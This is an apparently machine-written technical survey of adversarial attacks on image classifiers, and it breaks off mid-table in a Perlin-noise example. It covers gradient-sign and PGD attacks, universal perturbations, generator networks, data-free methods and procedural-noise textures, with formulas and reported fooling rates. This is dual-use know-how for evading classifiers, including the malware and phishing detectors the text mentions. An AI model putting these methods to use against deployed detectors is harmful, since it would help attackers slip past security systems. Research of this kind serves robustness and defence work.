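# Adversarial attacks built from learned generators, from hand-designed patterns, and from a labelled dataset alone

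## What an attacker may know: weights, outputs, other models and data

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label while a person still sees the original content. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the pixel difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists 2004 work on spam filters among the early instances. In 2013, two groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently showed how to find adversarial examples by gradient-based optimisation, and Szegedy's group showed that they also exist for deep image classifiers.

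The usual method optimises the perturbation for one image at a time against the classifier under attack, called the victim model. An attacker can skip this step by training a second neural network, called a generator, to output perturbations in a single pass, by drawing a fixed texture or geometric pattern over the image, or by computing the perturbation from a labelled dataset without any classifier.

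These methods matter mostly because real attackers often lack access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, gives the example of a malware author who must get past a victim's detector but cannot query it beforehand. Attackers also use crude methods in practice. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

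### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights of the victim and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation over a set of allowed perturbations. With the most common choice of set it reads

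$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The L∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint keeps the altered image within a box around the original, called the L∞ ball. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of 16/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker seeks a high loss in order to change the model's label, and the attack succeeds if the label for $x+\delta$ differs from $y$.

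The simplest way to attack this problem takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its linear approximation around $x$. Under that approximation each pixel contributes its own change times its own gradient, so the best move is to push every pixel to the edge of the budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

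This is the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised the error of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget is four times 16/255, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read them after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method raised a convolutional network's error to 87.15% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

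Goodfellow and colleagues explained these numbers as the sum of many small effects. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the gradient-sign perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if every weight has size 0.001 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the shift is about 4.5. If the changes stay the same size but their signs are chosen by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift falls to about 0.012, nearly 400 times less. In this toy model, then, almost all of the damage comes from the pattern of signs rather than the amount of noise.

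The signs come from the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the victim network's weights, because the calculation runs backwards through every layer. An attacker without the weights has to get a useful pattern of signs from another source, and each of the methods above uses a different one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) strengthens the attack by taking many small gradient-sign steps and moving the result back inside the ball after each one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that PGD comes close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. They also trained classifiers on PGD examples, a defence called adversarial training, and attacked them with and without access to the weights. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against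 the strongest attack that used its weights and 64% against attacks prepared on other models. Their MNIST model kept 89% and 95%, respectively.

### One perturbation for many images

The gradient-sign step is computed separately for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed perturbation $v$ could change the label of most images it is added to. They required $\|v\|_p \le \xi$ and a label change on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of natural images, where $\delta$ is now the fraction whose label may stay the same.

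Their algorithm starts from $v = 0$ and works through a sample of images. If adding the current $v$ already changes an image's predicted label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra step that moves the image, with $v$ added, across the classifier's decision boundary. It then adds that step to $v$ and projects the sum back into the allowed ball. It makes several passes over the sample and stops once $v$ changes enough labels. The algorithm needs the model's weights to compute the gradients for finding the smallest step, but it doesn't need true labels because it only compares the model's predictions with and without $v$.

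The perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Using only 500 training images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

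The perturbations also carried over between networks, a property called transferability. A perturbation computed on one network changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels when added to the inputs of another. Those computed on VGG-19 transferred well, changing at least 53% of the labels on every other network tested, while those computed on GoogLeNet transferred less well. A network can also have more than one such perturbation. Shuffling the sample produced different ones for GoogLeNet, with normalised inner products no higher than 0.1. They had a similar effect, moving most altered images into a small number of dominant labels.

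A perturbation that does not depend on the image, and only partly on the network, must exploit something that many images and networks have in common. An attacker with little access may therefore be able to find such a perturbation without the victim's gradients.

### Five resources

Five things an attacker may hold decide which routes are open.

1. The victim's weights.
2. The victim's outputs, which the attacker gets by sending it queries.
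3. A pretrained surrogate, meaning another trained model whose weights the attacker can read.
4. Images from the victim's domain, such as photographs of faces if the victim recognises faces.
5. Labelled images from the victim's own training set.

A white-box attack uses the victim's weights. (NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, training data included, but the gradient-sign step needs only the weights, the image and its label.)

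A query attack uses the model's outputs. Some services return a confidence score for every class, some only for the top few, and some return only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

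A transfer attack uses one or more surrogate models. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to the surrogates, runs a method such as PGD on them, and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

A data-free attack uses the weights of the victim model or a surrogate, but no real images from the training distribution. The 2016 algorithm relies on training images, which *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) calls a major drawback because an attacker will rarely have them. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) start from random noise and report higher average fooling rates on ImageNet than methods that use real images.

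A no-box attack uses neither the victim's weights nor its outputs, but papers differ on what data the attacker may have. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) allows about 20 images from the same domain but forbids the training set. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) allows a reference dataset that may come from the same distribution as the training data.

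A dataset-only construction uses only the fifth resource. The attacker computes the perturbation from labelled training examples, without using a trained classifier or making any queries.

| Setting | Victim's weights | Victim's outputs | Pretrained surrogate | Images from the domain | Labelled training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | available | not needed | for universal perturbations | not needed |
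| Query | no | yes | optional | optional | optional |
| Transfer | no | no | yes | optional | often indirectly, through the surrogate |
| Data-free | yes, or a surrogate's | not needed | yes, or the victim's weights | no | only indirectly, through the weights |
| No-box | no | no | usually forbidden | none, a few or many, depending on the author | usually forbidden |
| Dataset-only | no | no | no | not needed | yes |
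| Fixed pattern | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

### Why the settings do not form a ladder

The first few rows of the table run from stronger attackers to weaker ones. The remaining rows can't be ranked this way, because models and data are different kinds of resource and an attacker can have plenty of one but little of the other.

Taxonomies disagree most clearly about the dataset-only attacker, which is gray-box in one, close to no-box in another, and excluded from no-box in the rest. This attacker has no model, which is less than a transfer attacker has, but may have every labelled image the victim was trained on. Li and colleagues would not count that as a no-box attack. Neither would *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which rules out access to the training data. It also assumes the attacker's own sample is small,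 on the grounds that a large one would let the attacker train a close copy of the victim and so make the ban pointless. NIST lists access to data distributed like the training set among the common assumptions of "gray-box" attacks, which it places between white-box and black-box.

At the other extreme, an attacker who uses a fixed pattern needs fewer resources than any other in the table. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) reserves the term no-box for attacks that are both "model-free" and "data-free". The attack it proposes alters the high-frequency part of an image, its edges and fine textures, without consulting a model or a training set. The label is still applied to very different attackers. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, test three attacks as "no-box", and one of them relies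 on CLIP, a large pretrained image–text model.

A pretrained surrogate also gives an attacker information about the data it was trained on, and in most experiments the victim was trained on the same data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed 18 published techniques and found that in nearly all of them the surrogate and target shared training data as well as labels. To remove the overlap, they scraped about two million images from the web and trained surrogates on those. Generators trained against their two-class surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard ImageNet models by 10.7% to 20.5% on average. Suya and colleagues record an attacker who has only a pretrained surrogate as having no data, and then grade the attack by how much the surrogate's training data overlaps with the victim's.

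Their survey sorts attacks along four axes (whether the attacker can query, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data), with pretrained models as a further sub-axis. Several cells of the resulting grid are empty. For example, they found no attack without query access that used plentiful data from a different distribution, although anyone who can download images is in that position. More information does not guarantee a better attack. They adapted a strong query attack to a service that returns the top label with its confidence score, but an existing method that uses only the label beat it in most of their comparison.

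### Two senses of "dataset-only"

Some authors describe their attackers as having only data and then let them train a model on it. Li and colleagues train a small image-reconstructing network on the 20 images, and Bose and colleagues give the attacker a "representative classifier" to optimise against. These attackers have only data in a loose sense, because they go on to use a surrogate model. Their attacks are then transfer attacks, which take gradients through the surrogate and rely on them to carry over to the victim.

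In the strict sense of an attack built from a labelled dataset alone, nobody trains a classifier at any point. A toy version shows that this is possible. It averages all the training images of cats and all those of dogs, subtracts the cat average from the dog average, and keeps only the sign of each pixel. Adding $\varepsilon$ times that pattern to a picture of a cat moves it towards the dogs. A linear classifier would be vulnerable to this shift because, as Bose and colleagues note, linear classifiers are mostly sensitive to the mean of each class. Deep networks are not linear, so the attack is not guaranteed to work against them.

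Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, give a much better-founded construction. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity function between inputs that describes how a very wide neural network learns from data. With the NTK, they can write such a network's predictions after training as a formula in the training images and their labels. They differentiate this formula with respect to the input and take a gradient-sign step, so they can compute the perturbation before anyone has trained the target network.

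This formula is itself a classifier, because it amounts to a regression fitted to the labels, so it is slightly unclear whether the method meets the strict sense. Tsilivis and Kempe call it "training-free" because it uses no gradient descent and the attacker reads no trained weights, which is a reasonable criterion. The kernel depends on the network's architecture, so the attacker also has to assume an architecture, which is not one of the five resources.

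Unlike the other settings, the strict sense limits the attacker's method rather than their access. Someone with a full labelled training set and a few graphics cards could train a surrogate, but the strict sense rules this out, so it is a bit artificial as a model of a real adversary. Its value is mainly scientific. If a perturbation computed from the data alone fools a network, then part of the network's weakness was present in the data and the architecture before training.

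### Two ways to count success

Reported results depend on which measure a paper uses. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after the perturbation, whether or not the first label was right. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model labels wrongly. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean images right, and a weak perturbation added to all 100 changes none of its predictions, the fooling rate is 0% but the attack success rate is 20%.

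| Before | After | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72 |
| right | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | right | 2 |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 4 |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 14 |

The label changes on 8 + 2 + 4 images, so the fooling rate is 14%. The final label is wrong on 8 + 4 + 14 images, so the attack success rate is 26%. Without any perturbation, the fooling rate would be zero, but the attack success rate would be 20%, the classifier's ordinary error. Many researchers avoid counting these ordinary errors by attacking only images that the model classified correctly, which gives a success rate of 8 out of 80, or 10%.

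The gap between the three metrics narrows as attacks get stronger. Say an attack turns 70 of the 80 correct images wrong, and of the 20 that were already wrong, 2 become right, 14 change to another wrong label and 4 keep their label. Then 86% of all labels change, 88% of all images end up wrong, and 87.5% of the initially correct images turn wrong. The choice of metric therefore matters most for weak attacks, which attackers with few resources tend to have.

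Papers use the same name for different numbers. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) uses "fooling rate" for changed predictions, the 14% in the example. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, uses both "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" for the 10%. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses "success rate" for a change in the predicted label. Li and colleagues report the victim's remaining accuracy, here 74%. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define the fooling rate as the share of examples that fool the victim among those that already fool the surrogate. If 20 of the 100 altered images fooled a surrogate and 5 of those also fooled the victim, this rate would be 25%. It would also be 25% if only 4 images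 fooled the surrogate and 1 of those fooled the victim.

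## 2017–2018: the first generator networks, and perturbations made without data

The attacks of 2013 to 2016 run a new computation for every image, or for every universal perturbation. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) proposed training a second network once to output altered images. They took the idea from artistic style transfer, where early programs ran gradient descent on each picture and later ones trained a network to apply the style in one forward pass.

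A trained generator saves time at the moment of attack. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed the production of 1,000 adversarial examples. A strong optimisation-based attack took more than three hours, the gradient-sign method took 0.06 seconds, and their generator took less than 0.01 seconds, not counting the time needed to train it. Since the gradient-sign method was already fast, the main gain is over the slow, strong attacks.

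Baluja and Fischer trained one network per target class, so targeting all ten digits took ten networks. Their loss, which needs no true labels, has two parts. One penalises the distance between the altered image and the original. The other compares the classifier's output on the altered image with an edited copy of its output on the original, in which the target class gets 1.5 times the highest probability and the other classes keep their order. When an altered 3 is classified as a 7, the classifier should therefore still rank 3 second, which helps to keep the change small.

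On MNIST, the most successful of the three designs hit the target class between 69.1% and 95.9% of the time. Lowering the penalty on changing the image raised the success rate but made the digits less faithful to the originals. The attack also transferred badly. One network succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it was trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. The rate was 15.7% on one of those four that differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights. Hitting a chosen class is harder than causing any error, but the low rate still suggests that the network had fitted one particular set of weights.

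### Generative Adversarial Perturbations, step by step

The loss in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* discourages large changes but sets no limit on them. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) added a fixed limit and used the same design for universal and image-specific attacks. Its method, GAP, repeats five steps during training.

1. The generator $G$ takes an input $z$. For a universal perturbation, $z$ is a single image of random noise, which stays fixed throughout. For an image-specific perturbation, $z$ is the image under attack.
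2. $G$ outputs a pattern of the same size as the image.
3. The program scales the pattern to the budget: $\delta = \min\left(1, \varepsilon / \|G(z)\|_\infty\right) \cdot G(z)$. If the largest entry is 40 and $\varepsilon$ is 10, every entry shrinks to a quarter. A pattern already within the budget stays as it is.
4. The program adds $\delta$ to a training image and clips the sum to the valid range of pixel values, which gives $\hat{x}$.
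5. The victim classifier $f$, with its weights frozen, computes class probabilities for $\hat{x}$. A loss compares them with what the attacker wants, and gradient descent updates the weights of $G$ only.

For an untargeted attack the loss is

$$\ell = -\log H\left(f(\hat{x}), y\right),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the true label. Lowering $\ell$ raises $H$. The logarithm makes an image count for less once the classifier gets it badly wrong, because the derivative of $-\log H$ is $-1/H$. For a targeted attack, the attacker minimises $\log H(f(\hat{x}), t)$ instead, where $t$ is the target class.

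With the same budget of 10 as the 2016 algorithm, GAP changed 83.7% of VGG-16's labels on the ImageNet validation set, compared with 78.8% for the 2016 algorithm. On VGG-19, GAP changed 80.1% and the 2016 algorithm 77.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a budget of 2,000 on the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), or roughly 5 per pixel value. GAP again did better on both VGG networks, but on the much deeper ResNet-152 it changed only 79.5% of labels, compared with 88.5% for the 2016 algorithm.

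Giving the generator the image did not always help in untargeted attacks. The image-specific version changed 98.3% of labels on Inception-v3 but 80.8% on VGG-16, where the single fixed pattern did slightly better. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that the image-specific version also converged to simple patterns that work on most images. The image mattered more in targeted attacks. Averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes, image-specific perturbations sent 89.1% of images to the target class, compared with 52.0% for a universal perturbation, and took 0.28 milliseconds per image.

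### NAG and the diversity term

GAP's universal generator produces one perturbation from one noise image. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) wanted a generator that would produce a different universal perturbation for every random input, so that sampling from it would show the whole range of perturbations that fool a given classifier.

The method adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real ones. There is no collection of real universal perturbations to train a discriminator on, so the frozen victim classifier takes its place. The generator takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Its last layer squashes every output value into the range −1 to 1 and multiplies it by 10, so the perturbation always stays within the budget.

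The fooling loss is $L_f = -\log(1 - q_c)$. Here $c$ is the label that the classifier predicts for the clean image, and $q_c$ is the probability it still gives to $c$ after the perturbation. On its own, this loss would allow the generator to return the same strong perturbation for every input. The diversity term works against that:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n} d\left(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\right).$$

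In each training batch, every image $x_n$ passes through the classifier twice, once with its own perturbation $\delta_n$ and once with another from the same batch, $\delta_{n'}$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of class probabilities. The image is the same both times, so any distance comes from the perturbations, and the generator lowers its loss by producing perturbations that change the classifier's output in different ways.

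More diverse perturbations are somewhat less effective at fooling the network. On ResNet-50, with a weight of 0.1 on the diversity term, the generator changed 89.0% of labels, and 253 classes accounted for 95% of the new predictions. A weight of 1 gave 86.6% and 315 classes, and a weight of 10 gave 76.3% and 348. On VGG-F, a smaller network, NAG's perturbations spread over 257 classes, compared with 173 for the 2016 algorithm.

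This count measures differences in predictions, which is almost exactly what the diversity term rewards. It doesn't measure how much the perturbations differ as images. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues compared perturbations by eye and found that repeated runs of the 2016 algorithm produced very similar patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported inner products near zero between perturbations from such runs. Both findings can be true, because a fine texture shifted by a few pixels looks much like the original, but the inner product of the two can be close to zero.

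NAG was also the stronger attack. On the 36 pairs of networks with figures for both methods, its perturbations changed 66.9% of labels on average, against 57.7% for the 2016 algorithm. Training against several classifiers at once improved transfer further. A generator trained on four networks changed 76.4% of labels on three others, while generators trained on only one of the four changed between 60.2% and 71.3%. From 2019 on, generators built to cross domains were designed mainly for this kind of transfer.

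### What the generator takes from the classifier

Once training ends, as Poursaeed and colleagues point out, the attacker can discard the classifier and keep only the generator. This makes the generator look independent of its victim. The chain rule shows why it isn't. If $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights, each training step needs

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{x}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \delta} \cdot \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \phi}.$$

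The first factor is a pixel gradient like the one in the gradient-sign method, so computing it requires the victim's weights. The second and third factors involve only the clipping, the scaling and the generator. A trained generator is in effect a compressed record of many such pixel gradients, so the attacker still needs white-box access, but while training the generator rather than when using it.

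Xiao and colleagues named this setting "semi-whitebox". Their method, AdvGAN, keeps the frozen classifier and adds a discriminator to make the altered images look real. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, its attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. The benefit may be specific to that setting, since Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they tried a similar loss term for universal perturbations.

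AdvGAN can also attack a victim model without access to its weights or gradients. Xiao and colleagues queried the victim, trained a copy on its predictions, and then trained the generator against the copy. When they built the copy from ordinary images only, the attack succeeded on 10.3% and 13.3% of images for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. When they kept querying the victim with the generator's latest outputs and updating the copy, success rose to 78.5% and 81.8%.

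Adversarial training weakened both versions of the attack. The robust MNIST model published by Mądry's group still classified 88.9% of digits correctly under the semi-whitebox attack and 92.8% under the black-box one. The second result took first place in a public black-box challenge, although the model misclassified only about 7% of digits.

These generators also need data. NAG was trained on 10,000 ImageNet training images, and when Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues cut these to 1,000, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell from 87.2% to 61.5%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) still uses 10,000 ImageNet training images, or 500 in its limited-data setting.

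### Keeping the model and dropping the images

Without images, an attacker has no predictions to change. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, therefore aimed at the inside of the network. They fed it the perturbation alone and adjusted the pixels to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. With $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ for the mean activation of layer $i$, the loss is

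$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \bar{l}_i(\delta).$$

Because of the logarithms, doubling a layer's weak response counts as much as doubling another's strong one, so the perturbation has to disturb every layer. The strong, meaningless activations are meant to overwhelm the useful ones when the perturbation is added to a real image. The perturbation's pixels soon reach the limit of ±10, where clipping cancels any further change, so Mopuri and Garg halved the perturbation every 300 steps and continued optimizing.

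The method took between 54 and 128 seconds per network, compared with one to four hours for the 2016 algorithm. It changed more than 80% of predicted labels on two older, shallower networks, but only 56.4% on GoogLeNet and 43.6% on VGG-19. Perturbations made for one network and tested on another changed 41.3% of labels on average.

Fast Feature Fool compares more favourably with the 2016 algorithm when that algorithm uses images from a different dataset than the one the target network was trained on. Mopuri and Garg ran the 2016 algorithm on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs, to attack a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. It changed 28.2% of the predicted labels, half as many as Fast Feature Fool changed without any photographs.

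GD-UAP, introduced in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, refines this approach. It uses the L2 norm of each layer's response instead of the mean, and halves the perturbation only once its pixels have stopped changing. Fast Feature Fool gives the network inputs between −10 and 10, but in a real attack the perturbation is added to an image with values from 0 to 255. GD-UAP can imitate this with what the paper calls a range prior, adding the perturbation to random noise with the same mean and range as the training images.

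With the range prior, GD-UAP reached a mean fooling rate of 69.24% on the network used to make the perturbation and 45.13% on other networks trained on the same dataset, the figures usually quoted for it. The rate on the network used to make the perturbation varied widely, from 91.9% for VGG-F to 37.3% for ResNet-152. Without the prior, the mean for that network drops to 57.6%, about the same as Fast Feature Fool's.

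Noise can replace images only because the loss is computed from activations. Given the same kind of noise, the 2016 algorithm, which tries to change labels, produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, compared with 10.3% for purely random perturbations and 71.4% for GD-UAP. Measurements on VGG-16 support the explanation that the disturbance builds up, since the relative change in activations grew from layer to layer. At the input to the final layer, the change was slightly larger than the original signal, whereas random noise of the same strength changed that signal by less than 0.1%.

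The loss does not involve classes, so it also works on networks that do not classify whole images. On a network that labels every pixel, GD-UAP cut the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 46.2% to 10.4%. A simple smoothing filter is a fairly good defence. It reduced the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 71.4% to 21.5%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 60.3%.

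### Reading images out of the weights

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, found a way to return to changing labels even without images. Because a trained classifier can score any input, they could start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the classifier's raw score for a chosen class. They stopped each search at a confidence drawn at random between 55% and 99%, so that the collection would include easy and hard examples. They called the results class impressions and made ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

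The impressions don't look like photographs, but they contain recognisable fragments of the class in many positions and orientations. The researchers then trained a generator on these 10,000 images with a fooling loss and a diversity term much like NAG's.

The same research group tested most of these methods on the same six networks with the same budget, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The rates are averages for attacks on the network whose weights the attacker used.

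| Method | Real images used to compute the perturbation | Mean fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 10.3% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 56.6% |
| GD-UAP without the range prior | none | 57.6% |
| GD-UAP with the range prior | none | 69.2% |
| Ask, Acquire, and Attack | none | 76.4% |
| GD-UAP given training images | yes | 81.3% |
| The 2016 algorithm | 10,000 | 84.7% |
| NAG | 10,000 | 88.3% |

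(The 76.4% seems to contain a copying error for VGG-19. With the figure given elsewhere in the paper, the mean is 77.0%.)

The most informative comparison is between NAG and *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, because their generators and losses are so similar. Replacing real photographs with class impressions lowered the fooling rate by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Most of the information the generator uses from the training images can therefore be recovered from the target classifier's weights.

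Mopuri, Uppala and Babu also tried to harden GoogLeNet against the attack by retraining it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, which lowered the generator's success rate from 75.3% to 62.5%. Training a new generator against the updated network, which required access to its new weights, raised the rate back to 68.7%.

### The pseudo-semantic method of 2025

Lee and colleagues take their substitute images from the perturbation they are building. They noticed that a half-finished universal perturbation contains features of many classes. A network assigned one of these perturbations as a whole to the class "safe", but assigned crops of it to "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

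At every step, the method adds the current perturbation to random noise, cuts out ten random crops and enlarges them to full size. It uses these crops as the images to attack, rotating, rescaling or shuffling them, and gives more weight to those whose predictions the perturbation barely changes. It keeps GD-UAP's activation loss and the budget of 10.

Lee and colleagues compared the result with SGA-UAP and AT-UAP-S, two recent attacks that use real ImageNet images. They computed perturbations on each of five networks and tested them on all five. Averaging their figures separately for the network used to compute each perturbation and for the other four shows a clear pattern.

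| Attack | Real images | Same network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-UAP | yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| AT-UAP-S | yes | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| Pseudo-semantic method | no | 90.0% | 70.4% |

The attacks that use real images do better against the network they were computed on, but the data-free attack transfers better to other networks. The comparison does not separate the effect of real images from that of rotating and rescaling inputs, a well-known way to make image-specific attacks transfer, so it does not establish that real images hurt transfer. GoogLeNet is also an exception, since the perturbations that SGA-UAP computed on it transferred slightly better than the data-free ones.

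The improvement since 2018 is harder to measure than it looks from the averages. Lee and colleagues list a fooling rate of 90.0% for GD-UAP on VGG-16, where the original paper reported 63.1%, and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, where it reported 71.4%. Different copies of the pretrained networks might explain this, but gaps of more than 25 points for the same method make comparisons across papers unreliable. The budget matters just as much, since raising it from 10 to 16 increased the average fooling rate of perturbations computed on ResNet-50 from 64.1% to 87.5%.

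The method changed only 9.5% of predicted labels on DeiT3, a vision transformer (a type of network that doesn't rely on convolutions), even with full access to the weights. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a loss designed for convolutional networks. Fooling rates were also low on two adversarially trained networks, at 19.8% and 13.1%.

### How free of data, and the reverse case

All of these attacks still use some data. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. GD-UAP does the same with 1,000 images from an unrelated collection, and its range prior uses the mean of the training set. Lee and colleagues chose their settings using 1,000 ImageNet training images. These images never enter the loss, and the 2025 results changed little under other reasonable settings, so the images probably helped only a little.

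Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, use "data-free" more loosely. Their attacker has the clean image and a public pretrained model, and the victim was made by fine-tuning such a model. The attack perturbs the image to push the public model's outputs away from their clean values. Its mean fooling rate was 25.9% when the victim had been fine-tuned from the attacker's public model and 15.0% when the public model had a different architecture. The victims misclassified between 8% and 15% of clean images, so if the fooling rate includes those errors, the 15.0% figure is very weak evidence that the attack works across architectures.

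Data-free attacks use a trained model without its training data, the reverse of dataset-only construction. Both kinds of attacker can partly rebuild what they lack. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu recovered usable images from the weights, and Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel formula replaces the trained network. Keeping the weights secret therefore hinders only data-free attackers, and only if no similar public model exists. To hinder dataset-only attackers, the owner would have to protect the training set.

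## 2018–2021: textures drawn from a formula

Universal perturbations often look like regular textures rather than static. The resemblance is strongest for a 2018 method by Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the activations of one chosen layer. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, pointed out that the perturbations this method finds for layers near the input look much like Gabor noise, a rippled texture that graphics programmers compute from a short formula. If the likeness is not a coincidence, an attacker can draw the texture directly, without the optimisation or the weights and images it needs.

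Programmers call such textures procedural noise and use them to add natural-looking detail to films and games. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested two kinds, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, on ImageNet classifiers. Each has four adjustable parameters in the paper's version, whereas an attack that optimises every pixel sets about 150,000 values.

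### Perlin noise

Perlin noise starts from a lattice, a grid of points with whole-number coordinates. A fixed table of shuffled numbers gives each lattice point a gradient, an arrow of length 1. To find the noise value $p(x,y)$, the program uses the four corners of the lattice square around $(x,y)$.

1. For each corner, it takes the dot product of the corner's gradient and the offset from the corner to the point. The result is positive if the point lies ahead of the arrow and negative if it lies behind.
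2. It blends the four results, first horizontally and then vertically, with weights from the curve $s(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$, where $t$ is the point's position across the square, from 0 to 1. The curve is flat at both ends, so no seams show between squares.

The attack pattern adds up several copies of this noise and passes the sum through a sine:

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x}, \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right), \qquad G(x,y) = \sin\left(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\right).$$

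The wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are the width and height of a lattice square in pixels, so unequal values stretch the texture. The number of octaves $\Omega$, from 1 to 4, is how many copies of the noise are used, each twice as fine as the one before. The frequency $\phi$ controls the sine colour map, which turns the smooth hills and valleys of the noise into bands, like contour lines on a map. A higher $\phi$ gives thinner bands and more edges.

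For a worked value, take both wavelengths as 60 pixels, one octave and $\phi = 36$. A pixel 30 columns and 15 rows from a lattice point has lattice coordinates (0.5, 0.25). Suppose the table has assigned these gradients:

| Corner | Gradient | Offset to the pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.75) | −0.5 |
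| (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.75) | 0.75 |

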